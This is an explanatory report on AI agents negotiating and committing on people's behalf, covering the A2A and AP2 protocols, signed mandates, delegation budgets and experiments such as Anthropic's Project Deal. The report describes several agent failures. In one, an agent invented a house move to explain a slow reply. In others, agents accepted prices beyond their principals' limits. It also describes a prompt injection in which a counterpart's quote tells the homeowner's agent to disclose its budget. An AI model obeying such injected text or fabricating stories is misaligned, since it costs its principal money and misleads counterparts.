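# Commitments Between AI Agents: Reliability, Audit, Rule-Making and Accountability to the People Represented

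## How an AI agent makes a promise on someone's behalf

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, signing or paying, in pursuit of a goal someone gave it. Most agents now in commercial use run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by Australia's industry department, describes a repeating loop in which the model plans a step, the software around it (the "harness") turns the plan into an action, and the result goes back to the model. This loop distinguishes an agent from a program that answers a single prompt.

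The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. An agent that deals with others on its principal's behalf is an AI representative. Human brokers and lawyers have long done this work, and companies' computers have exchanged standard order forms for years. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), two IBM employees, argue in their design study *From Conversations to Commitments* that agents make such dealings more frequent and more autonomous, but that negotiation and accountability between organisations are old problems.

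A commitment is a promise by one party to another to do something, often on a condition, that someone can later judge kept or broken. "I will finish by 30 June if you pay $4,700" is a commitment, but "We aim for early summer" hardly counts as one. Here, software "promises" when it produces output that people would call a promise if a human produced it, with no claim about understanding or intent. Reid and colleagues use words like "negotiating" in the same way. A protocol is a published specification of the messages agents exchange and what each message means.

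### One roof, two agents

A homeowner has a leaking roof and tells an agent to get it repaired for no more than $5,000. A roofer's agent handles enquiries and has instructions never to go below $4,400. The two agents exchange messages and agree on a price of $4,700, completion by 30 June, and a $1,000 bond from the roofer, who loses it if the work is not done as promised. Neither human reads the messages.

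Any price from $4,400 to $5,000 would have satisfied both sets of instructions. The agreed price of $4,700 is the midpoint, so the homeowner pays $300 less than the limit and the roofer gets $300 more than the minimum. Neither can know that the split was even, because each knows only one end of the range.

The deal contains two commitments. The roofer commits to finish by 30 June, with $1,000 at stake, and the homeowner commits to pay $4,700 once the roof is repaired. The second depends on the first, so someone, called the verifier, has to decide whether the roofer kept the promise. The three agreed terms do not always settle this, for example if the roofer finishes on 29 June and the roof leaks on 3 July.

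### What the agents send each other

The two agents come from different companies, so they need a common format. One candidate is the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, which Google announced in April 2025 and handed to the Linux Foundation, a host for open software projects, that June. Version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers, warns that almost all the field-level details in the 2025 tutorials are now wrong. As of 12 November 2026, the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate, according to Rijo (2026) in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*.

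More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), an announcement from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol. The announcement describes in most detail how phone assistants hand jobs to apps, such as Huawei's assistant Celia passing a long-running task to another company's agent. A homeowner's agent negotiating with a stranger's agent goes a step further, so the roof example illustrates what A2A's messages can carry and is not a report of common practice.

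A2A has four main objects, and the roof deal uses all of them.

The roofer's agent publishes an **agent card**, a file at a fixed location on the roofer's web domain. The card gives the agent's name and provider, the address for messages, the accepted login methods, and a list of skills. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a field-by-field listing of the version 1 definitions, a skill is little more than an identifier, a name, a description, some tags and optional examples. A2A has no shared vocabulary for skills and no standard registry of agents, as Ghumare points out in the second part of the guide. The homeowner's agent therefore has to find the roofer through some catalogue and infer from a line of prose whether "roof repair" includes slate. A card may also have a digital signature, which can show that nobody has altered the card since it was signed but not that the roofer does good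 work.

The homeowner's agent logs in and sends a message with a description of the leak, some photographs, and a request for a price and a date. Each A2A message has an identifier, a role and one or more parts, and a part can hold text, a file, a link or structured data. The role is either "user" or "agent". "User" means whichever side sent the request, which here is the homeowner's agent and not the homeowner. The definitions have no field for the person behind the agent or for what that person authorised. Signed mandates record this information, and they belong to separate protocols that run alongside A2A.

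Each agent sees only the messages the other sends, not the other's memory, tools or reasoning. The $4,400 floor stays private unless the roofer's agent states it in a message or reveals it through its bargaining. Eberhardt and Habiba examined a similar problem with an airline booking rooms from three competing hotels. A filter on outgoing messages can control fixed facts that someone has approved for release. It cannot limit what a counter-offer reveals, because the agent calculates the counter-offer from the figures it is supposed to keep private.

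The roofer's agent can answer with a single message, or it can open a task, which is a record with its own identifier and a current state. A task starts as "submitted" and moves to "working". It can pause as "input required" or "authentication required", and it ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". The agents can negotiate while the task is paused for input. The roofer's agent returns a price and sets the task to "input required", the homeowner's agent replies with a counter-offer under the same identifier, and this continues until both have accepted the three terms. The "authentication required" state is one place where a human could step in, since an agent that needs a credential or an approval can stop there and pass the request to its principal. That never happens in the roof deal, because the homeowner set the $5,000 limit in advance and the price stayed under it.

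An **artifact** is what a task produces. Here it could be a written agreement that lists the price, the date and the bond, either as a document or as structured data. The definitions require an artifact to have an identifier and at least one part. The roofer's agent decides the rest of the contents.

### What nobody has yet agreed

None of the version 1 definitions has a field for a price, a deadline, a bond or a remedy. The timestamp on a task records when its status changed, not when the work is due. The agents therefore have to send the $4,700, the 30 June date and the $1,000 as ordinary text, or as structured data, which works only if both agents interpret its labels the same way.

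The gap matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose 1 July arrives and the roof still leaks. If the task covered only the negotiation, it reached "completed" weeks ago, and the A2A record shows a success. If the task covered the repair itself, the roofer's agent sets the state and can mark the task "completed" whatever the condition of the roof. It can also mark the task "rejected", which the definitions permit at the outset or later, once an agent "can't or won't proceed". All of these states are valid and final, and none of them transfers the $1,000. The roofer's system should answer any further message on a finished task with an error, so the homeowner has to complain through a new task, which the roofer's agent can also reject.

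Problems can arise even earlier, when an agent accepts an offer. Eberhardt and Habiba ask what evidence shows that an agent's acceptance is an authorised commitment by its organisation. They conclude that using A2A does not settle the commercial terms, the authority behind them or how long anyone keeps the evidence. They worry about offers that change. Suppose the homeowner's agent checks the $4,700 price against its instructions while the offer includes carting away the old tiles, and the roofer's agent then drops the removal but keeps the price. The check and the acceptance may both be on record, with nothing to connect them to the same offer. A2A messages have a field for citing earlier tasks, but none for citing the particular offer being accepted.

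This is reasonable, because A2A is meant to let one agent hand any kind of work to another, and most such work involves no bond. An agent's card can also list extensions and mark one as compulsory, in which case the other agent must comply with it. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach to nuclear licensing, using a specialised version of A2A in which messages carry legal weight and artifacts serve as evidence. The paper describes typed messages and tamper-evident artifacts as features of A2A itself, but the version 1 definitions require neither. A roofing trade body could write something similar for bonds and completion dates. Until someone does, and both agents adopt it, what the roofer owes on 1 July has to be settled outside A2A.

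### Five layers of rules

At least five sets of rules apply to the roof deal, and they differ widely in who can read them.

| Layer | What it decides for the roof | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instructions | The $5,000 limit on one side, the $4,400 floor on the other | That principal, and the companies that run that principal's agent |
| The model developer's rules of behaviour | Whether the agent may bluff about its limit; when it must stop and ask | Anyone, for the parts a developer publishes; the training and the instructions that an agent's builder adds mostly stay private |
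| The protocol | Which messages are valid and what state a task is in | Anyone, though it takes a programmer to follow it |
| The platform's terms | Whether a bond is compulsory, what fee applies, which roofers the agent sees first | Anyone with an account, for the written terms; seldom anyone outside the company, for the ranking of roofers |
| The law | Whether the deal binds the homeowner and what a late roofer owes | Anyone, though many people would need a lawyer to apply it |

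The ability to read each layer is separate from control over it, and more basic, because a person cannot object to a rule without knowing it exists.

The platform layer is the one most likely to be missing. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into tiers by how much governance the interacting agents share. In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. A home-repair marketplace would be an example. The third is the open internet, which has no central authority. If the homeowner's agent found the roofer's card on the open web, no marketplace holds the bond or hears complaints, and the fourth row of the table contains only the terms that the roofer's own website imposes.

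Even where terms are public, nobody may have read them. In *Anumati*, a proposal for recording agents' consent, Kadaboina (2026) describes building a system at a consumer technology company that logged which version of the terms each user had accepted. The median user spent under four seconds on the acceptance screen. Agents could do better, since a language model can work through a policy clause by clause, but Kadaboina finds that neither A2A nor the Model Context Protocol, a companion standard for connecting agents to tools, calls for this. Neither has a standard way to represent versioned terms, record consent, or notify an agent that the terms have changed. If the marketplace raised its cancellation fee in May, the homeowner's agent could go on dealing there in June under terms it had never processed, and the homeowner might still be bound by them.

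### Whether the deal was sound, and whether the rules were

To check whether the homeowner got a fair deal, someone can start by comparing the instructions with the agreed terms. The price is under $5,000, the date is fixed and the roofer has money at stake. If the agent had paid $5,200 or ordered work on the wrong side of the roof, the homeowner could point to the error and ask for it to be corrected. The evidence for all of this is in the record of that one deal.

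A clean record of a deal does not show that the rules behind it were sound. Suppose a developer's training leaves an agent inclined to concede slightly early, so that homeowners pay $4,700 for a roof repair when a tougher negotiator would have paid $4,550. Each homeowner still pays $300 less than their limit, and the habit would not be visible in any single record. Yet across 1,000 such repairs, it moves $150,000 from homeowners to roofers, though no homeowner chose it. Refunding one homeowner would not help the other 999. Finding the habit requires comparing many deals, and correcting it requires changing the agent.

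A bad result can also occur under reasonable rules. For example, an agent with sensible instructions on a well-run marketplace can misread a photograph and buy the wrong repair.

Some of the people a rule affects never take part in a deal. Suppose the marketplace requires every roofer to post $1,000. The rule protects homeowners, but it also shuts out a competent roofer who can't spare the money. That roofer has no agent in the exchange and no broken promise to complain about, and an audit of every completed deal would find nothing wrong.

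## What people notice about deals their agents made

An agent that concedes slightly too early costs its principal money without leaving anything in the record that looks like a mistake. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an experiment that measured this kind of loss, then asked the people represented how satisfied they were. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes the experiment, a second-hand market among 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office.

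Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, the prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. The agents traded in Slack, an office chat program. Software gave the agents turns in random order, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents bargained in ordinary language with no fixed protocol, and none went back to its human for approval.

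Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Opus. Only one copy, an all-Opus one, was real, meaning that people handed over the goods. Participants learned which copy was real only after completing a survey about all four. In that copy, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

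### What a weaker agent cost

The same people and goods appeared in several runs, so Anthropic could compare a participant's results under Opus and Haiku, and the price of the same bike in different runs. These comparisons remove the advantage of owning better things to sell. The table gives the differences. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the two models were equally good, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05.

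| Measure | Result with Opus, compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |
| Preferred set of deals, among 28 people who had both models | 17 chose the Opus run, 11 the Haiku run | 0.345 |

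A price difference of two and a half dollars is a fair amount when the median item costs $12, and in a few cases the gap was much larger. An Opus agent opened at $60 for a lab-grown ruby and let several buyers bid it up to $65, while a Haiku agent opened at $40 for the same ruby and ended at $35. A broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 under Opus and $38 under Haiku. Anthropic cautions that because the agents chose which deals to make, the estimates may overstate the model's effect on the price of any one item if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

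The gap is hard to see in the last two rows of the table, which cover how people felt, and in their ratings of fairness. Participants rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages are weaker evidence than they look, because deals that are unfair to the buyer and deals that are unfair to the seller can cancel out.

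Anthropic interprets the survey as showing that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. That is probably right, but the survey was small. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer their Opus run for the ranking to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. If 70% of all such people truly preferred it, a sample of 28 would pass that threshold only about half the time. So people may have had a faint sense of the difference that the survey was too small to detect. The money gap was clear even in the same small experiment.

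The loss from having a weaker agent was also small enough to go unnoticed. The average participant made about five deals in the real run, so at roughly $2.50 a deal, a weaker agent would have cost that person around $13, spread over several objects they had half-forgotten they owned. And participants had a better view than any ordinary customer would, since Anthropic showed them their results from all four runs before asking them to choose.

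These results may not apply to the roofing deal. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, and one told Claude it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Models from one company negotiated both sides of every deal. The mixed runs were simulations, so no one paid a price that a Haiku agent had negotiated, and 17 of the 69 people did not finish the survey. A homeowner spending $4,700 will presumably check the deal more carefully than someone spending $12 on a plush dog, which would make a bad deal easier to notice. On the other hand, a roofing company has a commercial reason to use the best negotiator it can afford, and Anthropic says it did not make its market especially competitive.

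### Why a satisfaction survey misses the gap

Suppose a weaker agent would settle with the roofer at $4,900 and a stronger one at $4,500. The homeowner with the weaker agent sees a repaired roof and a bill $100 under their $5,000 limit. They have no record of the $4,500 deal, because it never happened, and they don't know the roofer would have accepted $4,400. They can compare the price only with their limit, which was a guess. If they had guessed $5,500, the same deal would look like a saving of $600, and they would probably report being happier with it.

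A larger survey would reduce the random noise in the average, but it would still measure only how people feel about the part of the deal they can see. Anthropic found the price gap by assigning models at random and comparing what the same goods sold for, a method that doesn't rely on opinions.

Economists have another way around the problem: they work out in theory what a good negotiator would have got. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, does this for buyers and suppliers who hold private information. Its benchmark is a game-theoretic model in which rational agents agree within two rounds whenever there is any gain to share. The study scores language-model agents on whether they close the deal, how many rounds they take, and what share of the possible gain they achieve, before and after counting the cost of delay. This works when the researcher sets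 both sides' costs and values, but nobody could apply it to the roofing deal without knowing the lowest price the roofer would accept.

People notice a bad deal when they have something to compare it with. One participant in Project Deal went to collect his purchases and found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office, a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claude didn't take the offer. Anyone can spot that mistake by looking up the price. A bad deal on a roof repair is harder to spot because there is no list price. Quotes from other roofers would help, unless all the roofers' agents had drifted towards the same high price. A rule requiring each side to disclose its model would at least warn the homeowner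 that a gap was likely.

### How well the agent knew its principal

The snowboard was a different kind of failure from the cheap ruby. The agent may have bargained well, but nobody had told it what its principal already had. Anthropic measured this kind of failure in a follow-up, using a method that does not depend on how anyone felt afterwards.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away. They talked with Claude about their reading for roughly five minutes, and an agent then pitched and haggled on a trading floor to get them something they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books by interest, and Anthropic compared that ranking with their agent's.

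The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the typical agent put about 27 in the right order, compared with 22 or 23 by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which seems fair. But the agent still got its person's preference backwards on nearly two pairs in five, which makes it a weak representative.

Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to information the agents lacked about their participants, and much less to the trading itself. The homeowner's instruction to fix the roof for no more than $5,000 is much shorter than a five-minute chat. It leaves out whether the homeowner would pay $200 more to have the work done before a family visit, or accept a July finish for $400 off. The agent settled on 30 June without knowing either, and a homeowner who never learns that these alternatives were open has no reason to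 miss them.

### Whether better instructions help

Some participants in Project Deal tried to get better deals by telling their agents to bargain hard, and one asked for lowball opening offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interview transcripts and mark which people had asked for aggressive tactics. Sellers who had asked for them were not statistically significantly more likely to sell. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average, and the difference was not significant after Anthropic controlled for asking price. Buyers who had asked for aggressive tactics paid 56 cents more, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

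The participants' instructions greatly changed how their agents talked but hardly affected the prices. One participant asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so through the whole sale of a jack-o'-lantern painting.

In Project Swap, a more tightly controlled experiment, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

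Prompts evidently can matter, though. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the MIT negotiation competition, in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so only the prompts varied. Each agent negotiated with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations over three scenarios: the sale of a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and a tenancy and a job offer, where both sides could come out ahead by trading concessions on different issues.

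The researchers used another model, GPT-4.5, to score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and compared the scores with the results. They also looked at dominance. Warm agents reached agreement more often. In the tenancy and job scenarios, this left them better off overall, because an agent that makes no deal earns nothing. When there was a deal, however, warm agents took a smaller share and dominant agents a larger one. The winning entry combined ordinary negotiation preparation with techniques specific to AI.

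Warmth also raised the other side's ratings of the experience. AI agents gave these ratings, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that they correlated moderately (0.54) with ratings from human counterparts. This is another reason to be cautious about satisfaction scores. A pleasant counterpart can raise them, and it is difficult to tell how much of the increase comes from manner and how much from the better terms that warm agents tend to concede.

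The competition's and Project Deal's results on instructions don't necessarily conflict, because a real effect can be visible in one study and too small to see in the other. The competitors had prizes, five days to refine their final instructions and a test environment, and with 120,000 negotiations even a slight advantage stands out. Project Deal had 69 people who gave one short interview each. Imas, Lee and Misra, whom Anthropic cites as evidence against its own result, found in 2025 that people's prompting strategies and demographic characteristics affect how their agents perform. The competition also used only one model, so it can't show whether a skilled prompt makes up for a weak model.

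How much an agent's quality matters may depend on its role in the negotiation. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) reports 1,049 games among fifteen agents, in which one agent held a sum of money and another asked for some of it. Which agent held the money explained about half of the variation in the amount transferred, and which agent asked explained about 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. Rewriting the appeal left the outcomes equivalent. If this carried over to the roof, the homeowner's own agent would matter far more than the roofer's sales pitch. But the money was fictional, and the asker had nothing to withhold, whereas a roofer can decline to fix the roof. The paper also notes that an asker might do better if it could supply evidence or make enforceable commitments, and a roofer can offer a bond.

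### Terms worse than the principal allowed

The losses described so far fall within the principal's limits, but agents also break those limits. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a set of simulated consumer negotiations, reports that some buyers' agents accepted prices above the user's budget and some sellers' agents agreed to prices below cost. The models that negotiated better, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, generally rejected deals that exceeded their budgets. A weak model can therefore both get its principal a worse price and break the principal's limits. The homeowner can at least spot a breach from the bill.

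The same experiments also produced deadlocks, in which a buyer's agent neither accepts nor rejects an offer and the conversation goes on. A homeowner waiting for a repair would notice that the leak continued, but might not know why.

Choosing the wrong roofer is harder to notice than either. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive order proposals and pay. The synthetic customers were looking for Mexican restaurants or contractors, so the set-up is close to the roof deal. The strongest models came near the best possible outcome for customers, but only with ideal search, and results worsened sharply as the market grew. Every model was also severely biased towards the first proposal it received, which gave response speed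 a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

For the homeowner, this could mean that the roofer whose agent answers first gets the job. The price is under the limit and the record is in order, but the record doesn't show a better roofer whose agent answered a minute later. These findings come from simulations with 2025 models. A newer agent may well wait for a second quote, but a homeowner who sees only the finished deal could not tell whether it had.

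The other side may also cheat. Vaccaro and colleagues list prompt injection among the strategies that worked in their competition and that ordinary negotiation theory does not explain. An agent using it writes text that the opposing model is liable to treat as an instruction. The roofer's agent might include a line in its quote telling the homeowner's agent to state its maximum budget. If the homeowner's agent complied, the roofer's next price would be close to the homeowner's $5,000 limit, and the homeowner would see a deal within that limit.

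### Asking the principal before accepting

Anthropic let its agents close deals without consulting anyone, but says in a footnote that it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world. In one exchange, two agents were arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, and one of them explained its slow reply by inventing a move to a new home and a story about a chair. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. Both employees went through with the outing, but an agent that invented the age of a roof could cost somebody money.

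People can't realistically protect themselves by reading everything their agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read all the output of their Claude agents. Many of them now build tools that show what the agents are doing. Compared with these employees, whose employer has organised its work around AI, a homeowner with one leaking roof has far less to read but also far less practice at reading it.

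The agent could instead stop and ask its user before accepting a deal. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) studies how a user's presence changes how an agent negotiates, and one of its sample transcripts shows such a pause. Two agents were dividing some hats, books and a ball. The other side offered both hats and the ball, which matched the opening position that the agent and its user had discussed. The agent had instructions not to accept an offer automatically just because it matched that position, so it asked the user whether to accept or probe for more. It pointed out that such a quick offer might mean the other side cared little for hats, and that holding out would risk losing a guaranteed result.

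That is a useful message, and more than anyone in Project Deal received. But the user still had to decide based on the agent's reading of the other side, with no independent view of what the hats were worth to that side. A homeowner asked to approve $4,700 would be in the same position. If a weaker model missed signs that a lower price was possible, its question to the homeowner would leave out those signs too.

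## Proving what an agent was authorised to promise

When the homeowner's agent accepts $4,700, the roofer's only evidence that anyone will pay is a message. An agent with a $3,000 limit could send the same message, and so could one whose owner only wanted quotes. A mandate is a record, usually signed, of what a principal has authorised an agent to do and within what limits. The roofer's side can check the acceptance against the mandate without ringing the homeowner.

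The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, defines mandates for purchases. Version 0.1 dealt mainly with buyers who approve each purchase themselves, according to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the protocol. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026 and added purchases that an agent completes while the buyer is away, as in the homeowner's case. *ActWithin* (2026), a paper on batches of delegated payments, still used version 0.2 as it stood on 20 November 2026.

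### From a wish to a signature

The homeowner says, "Get the roof fixed for no more than $5,000." The agent writes a draft mandate with the limits in fixed fields and repeats back its understanding of the purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the homeowner to approve the draft on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model, because the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. The homeowner reads the limits there and confirms with a fingerprint or similar, and the software signs the mandate. AP2 calls this mandate "open" because the final purchase hasn't been fixed yet. The agent can then continue without the homeowner present.

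A digital signature relies on a pair of keys, long numbers that a computer generates together. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one. Software reduces the document to a hash, a short string that works like a fingerprint, so changing $4,700 to $4,800 gives a completely different hash. It then combines the hash with the private key to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can run a test that succeeds only if someone used the matching private key on exactly that document. The test can't show whether the signer read or understood the document, or who was holding the device. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to close this last gap, arguing that a key proves possession but not who is operating the agent or whether its code is intact.

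AP2 also does not specify whose key must sign. The key can be the homeowner's own, or it can belong to the company that provides the agent, if the other side has that company on a list it trusts. In the second case, the "user's" signature is the company's statement that the user agreed.

### The $5,000 ceiling, field by field

The homeowner signs two open mandates. The checkout mandate sets what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate sets how it may pay. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the fields in each mandate, and a mandate can leave out some of the limits.

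| Mandate | Field | Entry for the roof |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Allowed merchants | The roofers the homeowner will accept |
| Checkout | Line items | One item, from a list of acceptable product codes |
| Payment | Amount range | Maximum 500000, currency USD; a minimum is optional |
| Payment | Allowed payees | Who may receive the money |
| Payment | Allowed payment instruments | One named card |
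| Payment | Allowed payment initiation providers | Companies that may start the payment; left out here |
| Payment | Execution date | Earliest and latest day for the payment |
| Payment | Agent recurrence | How often the agent may reuse the mandate; left out for a single job |
| Payment | Budget | A total across repeated payments; left out for a single job |
| Payment | Reference | The hash of the open checkout mandate, which ties the money to this purchase |
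| Both | Agent's public key | The key of the homeowner's agent, so that no other agent can use the mandate |
| Both | Type, issue time and expiry | The mandate's format version, and an expiry as short as the job allows |

The ceiling is 500000 because the amount range is defined in cents. The documentation's example for that field contradicts this definition by showing a maximum of 100.50, and the budget field is apparently in dollars. A developer who typed 5000 into the amount range would give the homeowner a limit of $50.

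The line-items field expects product codes, which suit a pair of shoes but not a roof repair. A roofer prices a repair after seeing the leak, and there is no code to list in advance. If the agent leaves the field out, the mandate limits the price and perhaps the payee, but hardly limits the work. Under AP2, a merchant unsure it can meet a loosely worded request can require the buyer to return and confirm.

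The fields also omit two of the three agreed terms, the completion date and the $1,000 bond. The execution date controls only when the payment is made, so a payment that AP2 permits on 1 July goes ahead even if the roof still leaks. AP2 leaves the contents of the checkout open, so the roofer can include both terms in the checkout it signs, but the homeowner's mandate would contain nothing to check them against. Someone could add a completion-date limit by publishing its name, its format and a rule for evaluating it.

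The mandates show that the homeowner authorised a payment, but there is no comparable record that the roofer allowed an agent to promise 30 June. The roofer's signature on the checkout shows only that someone used the roofer's key.

### What each side checks

Once the agents agree, the roofer's system sends back a signed checkout listing the work and the price. The homeowner's agent then signs two "closed" mandates with its own key. The closed checkout mandate contains the roofer's checkout and its hash. The closed payment mandate contains the payee, the amount (470000), the card and the same hash, which serves as a transaction identifier. It can also contain a payment date and data about fraud risk.

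The shared hash deals with a problem that Eberhardt and Habiba raised, in which a seller changes an offer after the buyer's agent has checked it. If the $4,700 checkout includes carting away the old tiles and the roofer's agent then drops the removal, the new checkout has a different hash and the mandates no longer match it. The hash protects only what the checkout spells out, so if the agents discussed the tiles in messages and the checkout just says "roof repair", the hash doesn't cover their removal.

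The roofer's system checks the checkout mandate. The credential provider, which supplies the payment details, checks the payment mandate against the $5,000 limit, and the roofer's payment processor checks that those details are for this checkout. AP2 requires ordinary code to do all these checks, even where a language model handles the conversation. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which carries AP2 mandates inside its checkout messages, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

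This arrangement keeps the homeowner's price ceiling fairly private. The ceiling is in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment side and not to the roofer, and only after the roofer has signed a price. A roofer that processed its own payments might still see the figure and remember it for the next job.

Each check ends in a signed receipt that records success or an error and includes the hash of the closed mandate. If the code can't determine whether a limit has been met, the receipt can carry an error that brings the homeowner back to approve the final deal in person. A successful receipt proves that the system accepted the order or the payment, but the roofer can receive it before starting work.

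### Knowing which agent is calling

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, as a standard for agent checkout, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as a way of authenticating agents to merchants. Authenticating an agent does not establish what it is authorised to do. A roofer could be certain which company's agent was calling and still not know whether the homeowner had approved $4,700. In a comparison cited by Aviv and colleagues, Hu and Rong found no agentic commerce protocol that fully secures both the authorisation and the accounting for settlement.

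Some researchers want an agent's identity to carry more information. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose an identity card that binds an agent to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting it runs in, with a separate signature for each. Someone who broke into the operator's systems could not pass the agent off as another developer's. Lin and colleagues go further and tie the agent to a person's biometrics and to a mathematical proof that the registered program is the one running. They built a prototype that verifies in milliseconds, whereas *InterSAGE* is a position paper with no performance results. Neither design would stop a correctly identified agent, running the registered code for its rightful owner, from misreading a quote.

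### When an agent hires other agents

The homeowner's agent might delegate parts of the job, asking one agent to hire the roofer and another to arrange waste removal. If it gives each the full $5,000 limit, the homeowner could owe $10,000 even though no agent exceeded its own limit. AP2 mentions delegation between shopping agents as a possibility but leaves it out of the current specification.

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, state that the budgets a parent agent gives its sub-agents must not add up to more than its own budget. They suggest holding back a reserve, typically 10 to 15%, and returning whatever a finished agent did not spend to a shared pool.

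Suppose the homeowner's agent allots $4,500 for the roofer and $300 for waste, and keeps $200 in reserve. The hiring agent can't accept the roofer's offer of $4,700. Then the waste agent finishes for $100, its unspent $200 goes back into the reserve, and the homeowner's agent can raise the roofing budget to $4,700 with $200 left over. If the roofer's offer expires before that happens, the homeowner loses a deal that would have cost $4,800 in all, including waste.

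Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics. A researcher agent, an analyser agent and a reporter agent shared a budget of 100,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), and the researcher could make at most six web searches. The budgets followed the rule in all 50 trials, which is unsurprising because the software checked their sum before handing them out. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system halted it. A token count arrives only after a model's response is complete, so the system can stop the next call but not the one in progress.

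Money is easier to control in this respect, since software can read the amount before any payment is made. Ye and Tan's agents, however, all worked under one orchestrating program that could see every budget. If the homeowner's agent hires agents from three companies, somebody has to keep a total that all of them obey. The rule also limits only amounts, but InterSAGE applies the same idea to permissions. It uses signed credentials, and each step can narrow but never widen what the previous one allowed. An agent authorised to buy roof repairs could then hire another to buy roof repairs, but not solar panels.

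### Checking authority again before paying

A signature stays valid after its signer has changed their mind. Suppose the homeowner signs the mandate on Monday. On Wednesday a cousin offers to fix the roof for free, so the homeowner withdraws the instruction. On Thursday a copy of the mandate still passes the signature test. AP2 recommends a short expiry, which limits how long a withdrawn mandate can keep passing.

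*Provable Authority* adds a check at the moment of commitment. Blackburn and colleagues separate the record of a grant, which never changes, from whether the grant is still valid. Before a payment, the system must confirm that the authority still stands, that the transaction exactly matches the approved one and that any required approvals are in place. High-risk payments need a live check. For others, the system may rely on a stored confirmation if it is no older than the shorter of two limits, one set by the transaction's risk and one by the organisation's policy.

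The paper's proposed system also enforces spending limits when payments happen at the same time. In its example, a procurement agent may spend up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 a month, with $5,000 left for the month. Two $4,000 proposals arrive together. If both are checked against the balance before either payment goes through, both pass and the agent spends $8,000. The proposed system reserves the first $4,000 before issuing permission to pay, so only $1,000 remains available and the second request fails.

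AP2 already has a cap on the number of payments and a cumulative budget that adds each payment on approval. *ActWithin* points out that counting approvals is different from counting payments that settle, so anyone combining the two needs an explicit rule. Otherwise, a payment that AP2 approved but that later fell through might keep using up the allowance.

*Provable Authority* is by five executives of ChainIT, which sells identity and payment products, and it describes a design but reports no tests. The reservation mechanism appears sound, and banks have long had to solve the similar problem of two withdrawals spending the same balance. It is less clear whether many companies would accept one firm's record of who may do what. The paper acknowledges remaining risks, including collusion, a break-in at ChainIT, and an authorised person who falls for a false invoice.

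### Valid signatures on bad deals

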